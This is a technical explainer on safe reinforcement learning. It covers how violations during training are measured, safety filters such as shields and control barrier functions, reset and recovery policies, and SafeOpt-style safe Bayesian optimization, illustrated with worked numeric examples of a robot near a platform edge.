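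The Lagrangian versions were safer but got less reward. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian got no reward on average and TRPO-Lagrangian got about 5% of PPO's, although Doggo learned to walk well when the algorithm ignored cost. The Lagrangian versions also still behaved unsafely during training, incurring about a quarter of PPO's cost. Ray and colleagues think this type of algorithm is inherently limited because it neither stores old experience nor builds a model of the environment, so it has to keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning from them.

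### Whether training has become safer since

Safety-Gymnasium (2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), agents in Safety-Gymnasium incur costs for touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet Safety Gym, a similar set of tasks. Most of the algorithms struggled to find a consistently safe policy because training oscillated near the safety limit. The paper's method, IP3O, had the lowest violations in two groups of tasks and was just behind the best method in a third.

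Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured violations during training directly. CRAX is a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors, which makes much longer tests affordable. Its designers trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. For four of the methods, they also calculated the average overshoot on the easiest level:

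overshoot = average over training of max(J_C − d, 0) / d.

An overshoot of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the permitted amount on average.

All four methods ended within the limit on a task in which a simulated humanoid has to run without speeding, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, increases its penalty when the system breaks the limit, yet its cost on this task exceeded the limit by more than 25 per episode on average. All four methods had noticeable violations in two navigation tasks. No method broke the limit in two other tasks, but we can learn little about the methods from this, since PPO, which ignores cost, also finished within the limit there.

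The PID version of the Lagrangian method had less overshoot than the ordinary version on every task where either broke the limit. PID control, the known remedy for swings, therefore makes training safer but does not eliminate violations.

These results cannot show how far violations have fallen since 2019, because Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the navigation tasks harder than those in Safety-Gymnasium and warn against comparing the scores. The newer measurements do show that well-known methods still break an average-cost limit during training. Other designs may bring some improvement. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that on Safety-Gymnasium, checking each action before the robot carries it out can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training.

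### Counting the harm done during training

To judge how safe a training run was, an experimenter can start by counting the violations. The platform robot fell 13 times, and if a fall can injure somebody, this total matters more than any other number. But totals are hard to compare between runs of different lengths, so Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate*, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps.

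The cost rate of a whole run can be low even if early training was dangerous. Counted per trip, the robot's rate over its first 400 trips is 3.25 falls per 100. If it makes another 3,600 trips and falls 18 more times, the rate drops to 0.78 per 100, below the limit, although the number of falls has more than doubled and the first three batches were as dangerous as before. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a very long run can obscure early harm. They also point out that a run that fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

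The overshoot in CRAX is better at detecting swings. If successive batches have 0, 2, 0 and 2 falls, the average meets the limit of one, but the overshoot is 0.5 because the good batches do not cancel the bad ones. However, overshoot does not count any harm within the limit. It is 2.25 for the 13 falls in the example, but a Safety Gym vehicle that met the limit in every episode would score zero, even if it made 250,000 unsafe steps.

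Neither measure distinguishes many brief violations from a few long ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. The longest run in each episode is divided by the episode's length, and the highest value in each batch of episodes is then averaged over the batches. Suppose the robot spends 12 of its 100 steps beside the edge. If all 12 are consecutive, the episode scores 0.12, and if no two are consecutive, it scores 0.01. The paper reports this measure separately for each third of training and averages only the worst tenth of the batches, so that safe behavior late in training does not obscure long unsafe runs early on.

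In some of their experiments, the final cost is a misleading measure of how safe the training was. In the Circle2D test environment, the reward rises as the system gets closer to a point inside a forbidden region, and each step in the region has a cost of 1. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The results below come from two versions of the environment and are averaged over three training runs. SAC-Lag is a Lagrangian method that reuses stored experience, and WCSAC is a variant that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes.

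| Environment and algorithm | Final cost | Cost rate over training | Longest unsafe runs in each third of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, SAC-Lag | 3.32 | 0.20 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.43 |
| Level 1, CPO | 6.98 | 0.12 | 0.49, 0.44, 0.35 |
| Level 3, WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
| Level 3, CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 |

On level 1, SAC-Lag's final cost meets the limit and CPO's does not. Over the million steps of training, though, SAC-Lag took about 200,000 unsafe steps and CPO about 120,000, and SAC-Lag's violations lasted longer. SAC-Lag is the better choice for training in a simulator, because only the finished policy will be used in the real world. If training takes place among people, SAC-Lag does more harm before it produces that policy. On level 3, WCSAC and CPO are indistinguishable by cost rate, but in its worst batches WCSAC stayed in the forbidden region continuously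 for half an episode or more.

P3O shows a similar reversal in CRAX. Among the methods that finished within the limit, it earned the most reward in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level, leading in more combinations than any other method. But among the four methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues examined, it had the largest overshoot on every task but one.

The measure of consecutive steps can also be misleading. On level 1 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest scores in the last two-thirds of training, at 0.22, but it had learned to cut through the forbidden region by the shortest path, and its final cost was 9.39, almost twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore read the measure alongside the cost. Batch size also affects the measure. In these tests, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch and the other methods collected one, and the highest of ten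 values tends to be larger than a single value. This tends to raise CPO's scores, so its lower scores in the table are probably not an artefact of batch size.

Episodes that end early distort the cost per episode in another way. In a task with a one-legged hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian seemed safer early in training than a rival method because its average cost per episode was lower. But its episodes were also much shorter, which left less time to accumulate cost. Dividing the cost by the number of steps corrects for this. The longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, however, is a poor measure of falls from the platform even when divided by episode length. A fall ends the episode, so the longest unsafe run is always one step, and a fall on step 10 scores 0.1 while an equally harmful fall on step 50 scores 0.02. The measure suits harm that grows with time, such as a motor overheating, but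 for falls a simple count is better.

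## Blocking dangerous actions before they are taken

An *action filter* checks every action the policy proposes and blocks or alters the dangerous ones before the robot moves. By contrast, an algorithm that raises its penalty after each batch of falls has to let the robot fall first. The Blocker in the Atari experiments was a filter trained on human decisions. Other filters calculate the danger from a model of the environment or learn to predict it from the robot's experience.

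A filter with a correct model can prevent every violation from the first step of training, but somebody has to supply that model. A filter that learns from experience doesn't need one, but it makes mistakes while it is learning.

### Shields computed from a specification

An experimenter who writes an override by hand has to work out which states are too close to danger. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) have a computer work this out. Their filter, called a *shield*, needs two inputs. One is a specification, a set of safety rules written in temporal logic, which is a formal language for statements such as "this must hold at every step". The other is a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. The model can leave out probabilities, but it has to include every response that could occur.

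Their simplest example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The algorithm controls the inflow valve and has to learn how to save energy. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

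The computer treats this as a game in which the controller chooses a valve setting and the environment responds with any inflow and outflow the model allows. The controller loses if a rule is broken. The computer works backwards from the lost positions to find every position from which the environment could force a loss, and the shield blocks any action that might lead to such a position.

At 94 litres, for example, the tank is in no immediate danger, but opening the valve commits it to three seconds of inflow, and at 2 litres per second with no outflow the level would reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Neither threshold appears in the specification. The game has 602 positions, and computing the shield took less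 than a second.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose freely and then replace any unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, in both cases, the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Any unnecessary blocking therefore comes from a vague model. For example, if the engineer knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to keep the valve shut above 84 litres.

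In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface and did not change learning performance. However, it read the depth and oxygen level from the game's internal state, which has no equivalent in a real workshop.

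Shields worked with several learning algorithms in these tests, including Q-learning, Sarsa and a deep neural network. Since the algorithm can be changed without losing the safety guarantee, the guarantee comes from the shield. A designer could supply both as one package, but someone would still have to write the specification and the model for each new tank or robot.

The guarantee no longer holds once the environment does something the model rules out. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, such an event counts as a win for the controller, because the controller only has to handle environments that fit the model. A shield that followed this rule literally would permit every action after detecting a rise in the water level that the model rules out. It would be better to treat the contradiction as an alarm and shut the valve.

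### Barrier functions

For a robot that can move at any speed, control engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead. This function of the state, h, is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The sign is the reverse of the one used earlier for the strongest safety limit. For the workshop robot, h can be the distance to the open edge in metres. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) turned such functions into conditions that a controller can enforce in real time, intended for use in cars.

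When a system moves in steps, the condition, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives it, is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state).

Here γ is a number above 0 and at most 1, unrelated to the γ that discounts later rewards. It sets the largest share of the remaining distance to the edge that the robot may use up in one step, so a small γ slows its approach. If the robot starts in the safe set and meets the condition at every step, it never leaves.

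Suppose γ is 0.2, so that the next distance to the edge must be at least 0.8 of the current distance. The robot is 2 m from the edge, each step lasts one second, and the policy proposes driving towards the edge at 1 m/s. That would leave 1 m, but the condition requires at least 1.6 m. The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition, cutting the speed to 0.4 m/s. It would not have changed a proposal of 0.2 m/s. Once the robot is 1.6 m from the edge, the filter allows at most 0.32 m/s on the next step. After ten steps at the maximum permitted speed, the robot is still 21 cm from the edge.

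This calculation assumes that the robot moves exactly as the model predicts. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery and the robot slides an extra 0.1 m towards the edge on every step. If it always drives at the permitted maximum, its next distance from the edge is 0.8h − 0.1.

| Step | Distance to the edge without slip | Distance with slip that the model omits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
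| 1 | 1.60 m | 1.50 m |
| 2 | 1.28 m | 1.10 m |
| 3 | 1.02 m | 0.78 m |
| 4 | 0.82 m | 0.52 m |
| 5 | 0.66 m | 0.32 m |
| 6 | 0.52 m | 0.16 m |
| 7 | 0.42 m | 0.02 m |
| 8 | 0.34 m | −0.08 m |

The robot falls on the eighth step, although the filter approved every speed correctly according to its model.

Lowering the permitted speed by 0.1 m/s restores safety. At 2 m the robot may then drive at 0.3 m/s, the slip adds 0.1 m, and it ends up 1.6 m from the edge, as it would on a dry floor. The same happens at every later step. Within half a metre of the edge, the permitted speed becomes negative, so the robot has to reverse to make up for the slip. The correction is equivalent to measuring the distance from a line half a metre inside the edge, because 0.2 × (h − 0.5) equals 0.2h − 0.1.

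The half metre follows from a general result. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that if model errors lower h by at most e per step, the condition still keeps h at or above −e/γ. For the robot, this bound is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5, or at most half a metre past the edge. That guarantee is useful if the edge is a painted line with more floor beyond it, because the robot can still drive back. If the edge is a real drop, the engineer must draw the line half a metre inside it for the guarantee to be of use.

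If an engineer does not know the size of the slip, the filter can estimate it. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) start with a rough model and compare its predictions with the robot's actual movements. A statistical method turns the differences into an estimate of the error and a margin of uncertainty, and the filter plans for the worst case within that margin. If the estimated slip is 0.10 m with a margin of 0.06 m, the robot may drive at 0.24 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge. When more data reduce the margin to 0.01 m, it may drive at 0.29 m/s.

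The guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Cheng and colleagues report that their method stayed safe throughout learning on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and following other cars, and needed much less data than competing algorithms. The estimate for a place the robot has not visited depends on how similar that place is to the ones it has visited, so a sudden patch of oil could still exceed the margin.

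### When no safe action is left

A filter can replace a dangerous action only if a safe one exists. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor has the corrected filter but can't reverse. After seven steps it is 0.42 m from the edge and the permitted speed is below zero. The robot stops driving, which is the best it can do, but it keeps sliding 0.1 m per step and falls off on the twelfth step.

Weak brakes can cause the same failure on a dry floor. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge, and it can reduce its speed by only 0.15 m/s per step. The filter applies full braking at once, but over the next three steps the robot covers 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 m, a total of 2.1 m, and goes over the edge. The barrier function for a heavy robot therefore has to include speed as well as distance, so that the filter starts braking while the robot can still stop in time.

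*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between safety conditions and the limits of the motors. For systems whose motion follows linear equations, it calculates the region in which a permitted action exists and gives a test of whether one will continue to exist. An engineer can run this test before the robot moves. Two safety conditions can also conflict with each other, for example if the robot has to reverse away from the edge and a person is standing behind it.

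When no action satisfies the condition, the filter by Cheng and colleagues returns the one that misses it by the least. This limits the damage where a small overshoot is harmless, but the guaranteed region grows beyond the safe set, as it does with slip.

Shields avoid dead ends because the computer works backwards through the whole game and rules out every position that lacks a safe continuation. If the starting position is ruled out, the engineer finds out before training begins. However, this method requires a model of every relevant position, and the number of positions multiplies as the specification and the model become more detailed.

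### A verified filter that works from images

Most real robots have to find obstacles with a camera. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents a filter that uses images and is still backed by a formal proof. The method, VSRL, first trains a neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety, using pictures made by pasting one image of each object in different places on a single background. The policy receives the whole camera image, and only the filter depends on the located objects.

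A computer program then checks a proof that any controller obeying a certain condition will never hit an obstacle. For a robot moving in a straight line, the condition amounts to

gap − ε > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2B.

The left side is the measured gap to the obstacle minus an allowance ε for image error. The first two terms on the right give the distance the robot covers before the next check, T seconds later, if it moves at speed v and accelerates at a. The last term is the distance it then needs to stop with braking power B. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s², checks every half second and allows 0.1 m for image error. It may keep its speed if the measured gap is more than 1.1 m, but to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² it needs more than 1.44 m. At a gap of 1.2 m, the filter would let the robot keep its speed but stop it from accelerating.

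Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, the standard algorithm that ignores cost, on four simulated tasks. The numbers are medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions during training, PPO | Unsafe actions during training, VSRL | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Following another car at a set distance | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
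| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The filter hardly reduced reward, and it nearly doubled the reward in the car task. In the cleaning task, the system could earn more reward by hitting an obstacle, which scattered new mess for it to clean up. The filter prevented this without any change to the reward function. Both algorithms struggled with the last two tasks, so the rewards on those tasks are weak evidence of how well a filtered system can learn difficult behaviour.

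The zeros depend on three assumptions: the image network never misplaces an object by more than ε, the model covers every movement that can occur, and every state the robot reaches through safe actions offers another safe action. Hunt and colleagues consider these assumptions mild for most practical systems, though they suggest testing the image network against deliberately misleading inputs. The first assumption is doubtful outside simple computer graphics, because a network trained on pasted pictures has no proven maximum error.

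VSRL also leaves out a second check, used in earlier work by Fulton and Platzer, of whether the system's observed movements still fit the model. On the slippery platform, that check could have raised an alarm after the first step, when the robot was 1.5 m from the edge instead of the predicted 1.6 m.

### Filters that slow down safe movements

A filter can keep a robot safe and still make learning harder, by altering actions that were never dangerous. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in ATACOM, a method related to barrier functions. Let k(s) be a function that must stay at or below zero, such as minus the distance to the edge. ATACOM adds a variable μ, which may not be negative, and requires

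k(s) + μ = 0.

For the workshop robot, μ is the remaining distance to the limit. The combinations of state and μ that satisfy the equation form a surface called the *constraint manifold*. ATACOM converts each command from the policy into a movement along this surface, so the learning algorithm can try any command without the robot leaving the safe region. As μ shrinks, the robot's movement towards the limit shrinks too, but its movement parallel to the limit does not.

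The original method also shrinks movements away from the limit, so a robot near the limit has trouble moving away from it. ATACOM-DC, a version by Magliano and colleagues, calculates whether each proposed action would bring the robot closer to the limit, and switches off the restriction if it would not. It keeps the original guarantee as long as the model and the limits are exact.

The experiments simulated a robot arm playing air hockey, a simpler arm with three joints playing the same game, and a drone following a target around a pillar. Each experiment had 15 runs with different random seeds. ATACOM-DC learned faster than the original ATACOM, and both had close to zero violations. An ordinary algorithm without a filter was still breaking the limits at the end of training in the drone task and in one version of the simpler hockey task, where it also performed better.

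Some violations remained. In the first stage of learning, the less restrictive filter could allow more violations than the original, and fast strokes caused small ones because the model omitted the arm's motor forces and its low-level controller. When the system also learned the limits from data, the usual procedure began with an unprotected warm-up phase. Leaving out the warm-up and fixing the safety margin made training faster and safer.

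### Learning which actions can be undone

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, built a filter that needs no model of how the robot moves. They treat an action as safe if the robot can undo it, and the robot learns by practice what it can undo. It trains two policies. The *forward policy* attempts the task and receives the usual reward. The *reset policy* tries to return to the starting state, and its reward is high when it gets close. Training goes through these steps:

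1. The forward policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The algorithm looks up Q_reset(s, a), its estimate of how well the reset policy could return to the start after that action.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the algorithm makes an *early abort*: the robot does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise the robot acts, and the forward policy continues.
4. After an abort, or when the time for the attempt runs out, the reset policy tries to bring the robot back to the start. The two policies can learn from each other's experience.
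5. If the robot has not returned after N attempts, somebody performs a hard reset.

Suppose the reset policy earns 1 for reaching the start and 0 otherwise. Q_reset is then the estimated probability of getting back, and a Q_min of 0.4 blocks any action that leaves this probability below 40%. As the reset policy improves, it can return from farther away, so the robot may explore a larger region. On the platform, the robot would first practise returning from neighbouring squares and later from the far end.

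The estimates can be badly wrong in states the robot has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random values and tend to disagree about unfamiliar states. Suppose five networks estimate the chance of return at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, and Q_min is 0.4. An optimistic rule aborts only if every estimate is below 0.4, so it lets the robot continue. A rule based on the average, 0.47, also lets it continue. A pessimistic rule aborts if any estimate is below 0.4, so it stops the robot here.

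In a small grid with inescapable squares, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% (median over ten runs) without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. Only the optimistic rule explored this grid efficiently, and the other two failed to solve it at higher thresholds. In more realistic simulations, the choice of rule made little difference, and using an ensemble mattered more. With a single network, the system failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

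In the pushing task, a simulated arm could knock a puck out of its own reach. The method earned as much reward as ordinary training and needed half as many hard resets, but it learned somewhat more slowly. In another test, a simulated running robot could jump off a cliff. There, the method needed about a tenth as many hard resets as ordinary training and earned substantially more reward, perhaps because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

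These comparisons overstate the gain in safety, because ordinary training performs a hard reset after every episode, even when nothing has gone wrong. The effect of the threshold is better evidence about accidents. In the pushing task, where Q_reset runs from 0 to 100, setting Q_min to 80 reduced hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward. Allowing more return attempts also reduced hard resets, from 64% fewer than ordinary training with one attempt to about 86% fewer with four. But the extra attempts save an operator's time after the robot gets stuck rather than keeping it from getting stuck.

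A reversible movement can still be harmful. The workshop robot could strike someone's ankle and then drive back to its starting square, and Q_reset would be high throughout. The method also treats all hard resets as equally bad. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach, and suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty.

### Predicting violations directly

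A *safety critic* is a learned predictor of how likely an action is to lead to a violation, so it can account for the ankle even when the robot can drive away afterwards. It can learn much as the table of reward estimates does. If a move causes a violation, the algorithm raises its risk estimate towards 1. If not, it shifts the estimate towards the estimated risk of the robot's next move. After enough falls, higher risk estimates spread from the last step back to the earlier moves that made the fall likely, so a filter can intervene while there is still time.

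*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) combines risk prediction with two policies. The task policy pursues only the task reward. When a violation becomes likely, a recovery policy takes over and steers the system back to safety. Unlike the reset policy in *Leave no Trace*, the recovery policy doesn't have to return the system to its starting state.

Before this learning begins, the algorithm trains on recorded data about violations. *Recovery RL* outperformed five earlier methods in every test environment, and it traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation and three times more efficiently on physical robots. Efficiency can improve through more successes as well as fewer violations, so these results do not show how safe training was in absolute terms.

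As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, a system cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. If the workshop robot's risk estimate for stepping off the edge starts low, the filter lets the robot fall, but if all estimates start high, the filter blocks everything and the robot learns nothing. The recorded data deal with this weakness, which every learned filter shares.

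Falls recorded beforehand, in a simulator or in earlier accidents, can provide the first examples without causing new harm. Such data help only with dangers that resemble the recorded ones, as the Blocker's failure in Road Runner showed. An alternative is to supply enough knowledge of the robot's movements to predict the first fall, but this again requires a model.

### Trials with a legged robot

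*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how a team at Google combined a trained recovery policy with an approximate model on a real four-legged robot. The learning policy controls the robot until the robot enters a *safety trigger set*. In these states the robot is close to falling, for example because its body is too low or tilts too far, but the recovery policy can still save it. The recovery policy then takes over. At each step, the model predicts the robot's future states, and the learning policy regains control once they are all safe.

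The team first defined the trigger set using the foot positions from which the robot could recover. They then adjusted it on the real robot while a random policy moved the legs, so people did part of the safety work before learning began. During learning, each use of the recovery policy brought a penalty.

| Task | Falls during learning | Use of the recovery policy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 0 | 20% to nearly 0% |
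| Walking with the left and right feet close together | 0 | Decreased |
| Balancing on two legs | 4 | About 82.5% to 67.5% |

In the two walking tasks, the robot learned from scratch without a fall or a manual reset. By the end of the second task, its left and right feet were 9 cm apart, about 41% closer than normal. Balancing needed so many training steps that the team first trained the policy in simulation. That policy could do one jump on two legs, and after practice on the real robot it could do up to four.

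These results are stronger evidence than a simulation, because the robot had real sensor noise and friction. They also show that the framework's reliability varied with the task. It prevented every fall in walking, but the robot fell four times when standing on two legs, where a small timing error can be enough for a fall. Yang acknowledges that the theoretical analysis ignores uncertainty in the environment and that the team tuned some of the rules for switching policies by hand.

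### Systems that depend on their filter

At the end of the balancing trials, the robot still relied heavily on its recovery policy. If the filter prevents the bad consequences of an action, the learning algorithm may not learn to avoid proposing it.

Suppose the workshop robot is beside the open edge, where its expected total reward is 40 for moving forward, 38 for moving away from the edge and 36 for moving back. Whenever the policy proposes stepping off, the filter makes the robot move forward instead. If the algorithm credits the result to the proposed action, it learns a value of 40 for stepping off, the same as for moving forward. A robot that breaks ties at random would then step off half the time once someone removed the filter.

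Hunt and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing a blocked action with a random safe one. In the example, stepping off would then be worth 38, the average of 40, 38 and 36, so the robot would learn to prefer moving forward. They expect a learner will probably avoid blocked actions for this reason, but do not guarantee it. If all the safe moves were worth the same, the random replacement would make no difference.

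Penalizing each blocked proposal gives the algorithm a clearer signal, but it can distort the task. When Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot on a grid with a moving opponent, the versions with penalties settled on worse routes. The only version that found the best route had no penalties, and in it the robot ranked three actions and the shield picked the first safe one. Even with penalties, Alshiekh and colleagues could not rule out that the trained policy would propose unsafe actions, so they advise keeping such a shield active after training.

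An experimenter who has to remove the filter anyway should count how often it intervenes, as Turchetta and colleagues do with their limit on rescues. Before removing it, the experimenter should also run the finished policy in a simulator without the filter.

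## Widening a region already shown to be safe

An algorithm can find out where danger begins without going there if it starts from something people already know to be safe and moves outward in small steps. Unlike a filter that learns to predict falls, it doesn't need examples of falls. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presented SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm of this kind. SafeOpt tunes a setting, such as a robot's speed or the strength of a medical stimulus. After each test, it calculates how much safety margin is left, and it tries a new setting only if the margin there cannot have run out.

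### One safe speed at a time

Suppose the workshop robot drives towards the open edge and brakes at a painted line. Its stopping margin is the distance from where it stops to the edge, and a negative margin means a fall. The experimenter knows that 0.5 m/s is safe and wants the algorithm to find the fastest safe speed.

At 0.5 m/s the robot measures a margin of 30 cm. The sensor is accurate to within 5 cm, so the true margin is at least 25 cm. The experimenter has also told the algorithm that the margin shrinks by at most 100 cm for each extra metre per second. Going 0.25 m/s faster can therefore use up at most 25 cm, so every speed up to 0.75 m/s is safe. In general, the algorithm may try a speed s′ if some speed s that it has already tested satisfies

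ℓ(s) − L × |s′ − s| ≥ 0,

where ℓ(s) is the lowest margin that the measurements at s allow and L is the steepest slope the experimenter considers possible. Mathematicians call L a *Lipschitz constant*. The robot next tests the fastest speed it has certified, and repeats the calculation there.

| Speed tested | Measured margin | Lowest possible margin | Fastest speed certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m/s | 30 ± 5 cm | 25 cm | 0.75 m/s |
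| 0.75 m/s | 20 ± 5 cm | 15 cm | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.90 m/s | 10 ± 5 cm | 5 cm | 0.95 m/s |

After three tests, the robot is allowed to drive almost twice as fast as at the start, and it has not fallen. Each increase in speed is smaller than the last because less margin remains. If the sensor's error were 2.5 cm instead of 5 cm, the last test would certify a higher speed, 0.975 m/s.

Now suppose the wheels lock and slide when the robot brakes from above 0.75 m/s, so the margin shrinks by 300 cm for each extra metre per second. The true margin at 0.75 m/s is 20 cm. The algorithm still certifies 0.90 m/s, where the true margin is 20 − 0.15 × 300 = −25 cm, and the robot goes over the edge. There was no sign of this in the earlier readings, because the margin shrank by only 10 cm between 0.5 and 0.75 m/s. That is a slope of 40 cm per m/s, well below the 100 that the experimenter allowed.

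With L set to 300, the algorithm would have tested 0.58, 0.66, 0.72, 0.77 and 0.80 m/s if each reading had matched the true margin. It would have stopped there with a margin of 5 cm, just below the 0.82 m/s at which the robot begins to fall. Safety during learning therefore depended on the value of L, which the experimenter had to supply before the first test.

### Gaussian processes

Real sensors rarely have a guaranteed maximum error, so SafeOpt calculates its bounds with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown curve. For every speed, tested or not, the model gives an estimate of the margin and a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near the tested speeds and grows with distance from them. The model treats the margins at any group of speeds as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called the *kernel*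 sets how strongly the margins at two speeds are correlated.

Suppose that before the first test the margin's standard deviation is 20 cm at every speed, and that the kernel gives the margins at 0.5 and 0.75 m/s a correlation of 0.8. One reading at 0.5 m/s, with a noise of 2.5 cm, cuts the standard deviation at that speed to about 2.5 cm. The same reading cuts it to about 12 cm at 0.75 m/s, a speed the robot has never tried.

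SafeOpt turns these numbers into a lower and an upper bound:

best guess − β × standard deviation, and best guess + β × standard deviation.

With β at 2, the bounds at 0.5 m/s are about 5 cm either side of the best guess, as in the table. The algorithm then chooses which safe setting to test next. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applied SafeOpt to the controller of a small drone, describes two groups of candidates: settings that might be better than the best so far, and settings whose measurement might show that new settings are safe. SafeOpt tests the candidate with the widest bounds from either group.

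If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt avoids every unsafe setting with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and approaches the best setting it can reach safely, which may not be the best safe setting overall. If a load shakes loose between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s but rides steadily at 1.3 m/s, the algorithm never finds the faster range, because it cannot certify that speeds above the unsafe range are safe.

### Programs that drop the conditions of the proof

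Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, compared this guarantee with the programs that people actually run. The guarantee requires the bounds to hold for all settings and all tests at once, so β has to be large enough. One valid formula is

β = ‖f‖ + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R measures the noise, γ depends on how much the tests could reveal, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail. The term ‖f‖ is the *norm* of the unknown curve, which is larger for curves that vary more sharply than expected under the kernel. Because the curve is unknown, someone has to supply an upper limit on its norm.

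As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the valid β with a rule of thumb, and so lost the guarantee. This is understandable, because the valid β can be too large to use. If β had to be 12 in the speed example, the uncertainty at 0.5 m/s would be 30 cm instead of 5 cm. The lowest possible margin would be about zero, so the robot could never try a faster speed.

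A limit on the norm is also hard to choose. With the standard deviation of 20 cm and the correlation of 0.8 from above, any curve with margins a and b at the two speeds has a norm of at least

√((a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 144).

Suppose the margin at 0.5 m/s is exactly 30 cm. If the norm is at most 2, the margin at 0.75 m/s must be at least 8 cm. If the norm can be as high as 3, the margin could be as low as −7 cm. So whether 0.75 m/s counts as safe depends on which bound the engineer chooses, and her experience with robots would give her little help in choosing the right one.

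*PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a limit makes the algorithm overly cautious, while too low a limit may lead to unsafe tests. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* includes experiments with limits that are too low, and a follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), reports that invalid limits led to significant violations. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure an algorithm's safety in practice if that safety depends on such a limit.

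Fiedler and colleagues propose two repairs. Real-β-SafeOpt calculates β from newer formulas that give narrower bounds. This restores the guarantee, but only if the limit on the norm is correct. Their other algorithm, LoSBO, leaves the norm out of the safety check. It needs only a maximum measurement error E and a maximum slope L, and it allows a new speed s′ if

measured margin at s − E − L × |s′ − s| ≥ 0.

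This is the rule the robot followed in the table. The Gaussian process still helps to choose the next test, but an error in it wastes a test instead of causing a fall. Fiedler and colleagues prove that LoSBO is safe under these assumptions, and report that it performed better than existing methods on several classes of functions. SafeOpt searches a fixed list of combinations, which would have 100 million entries for eight settings with ten values each, so they developed another version for problems with more settings.

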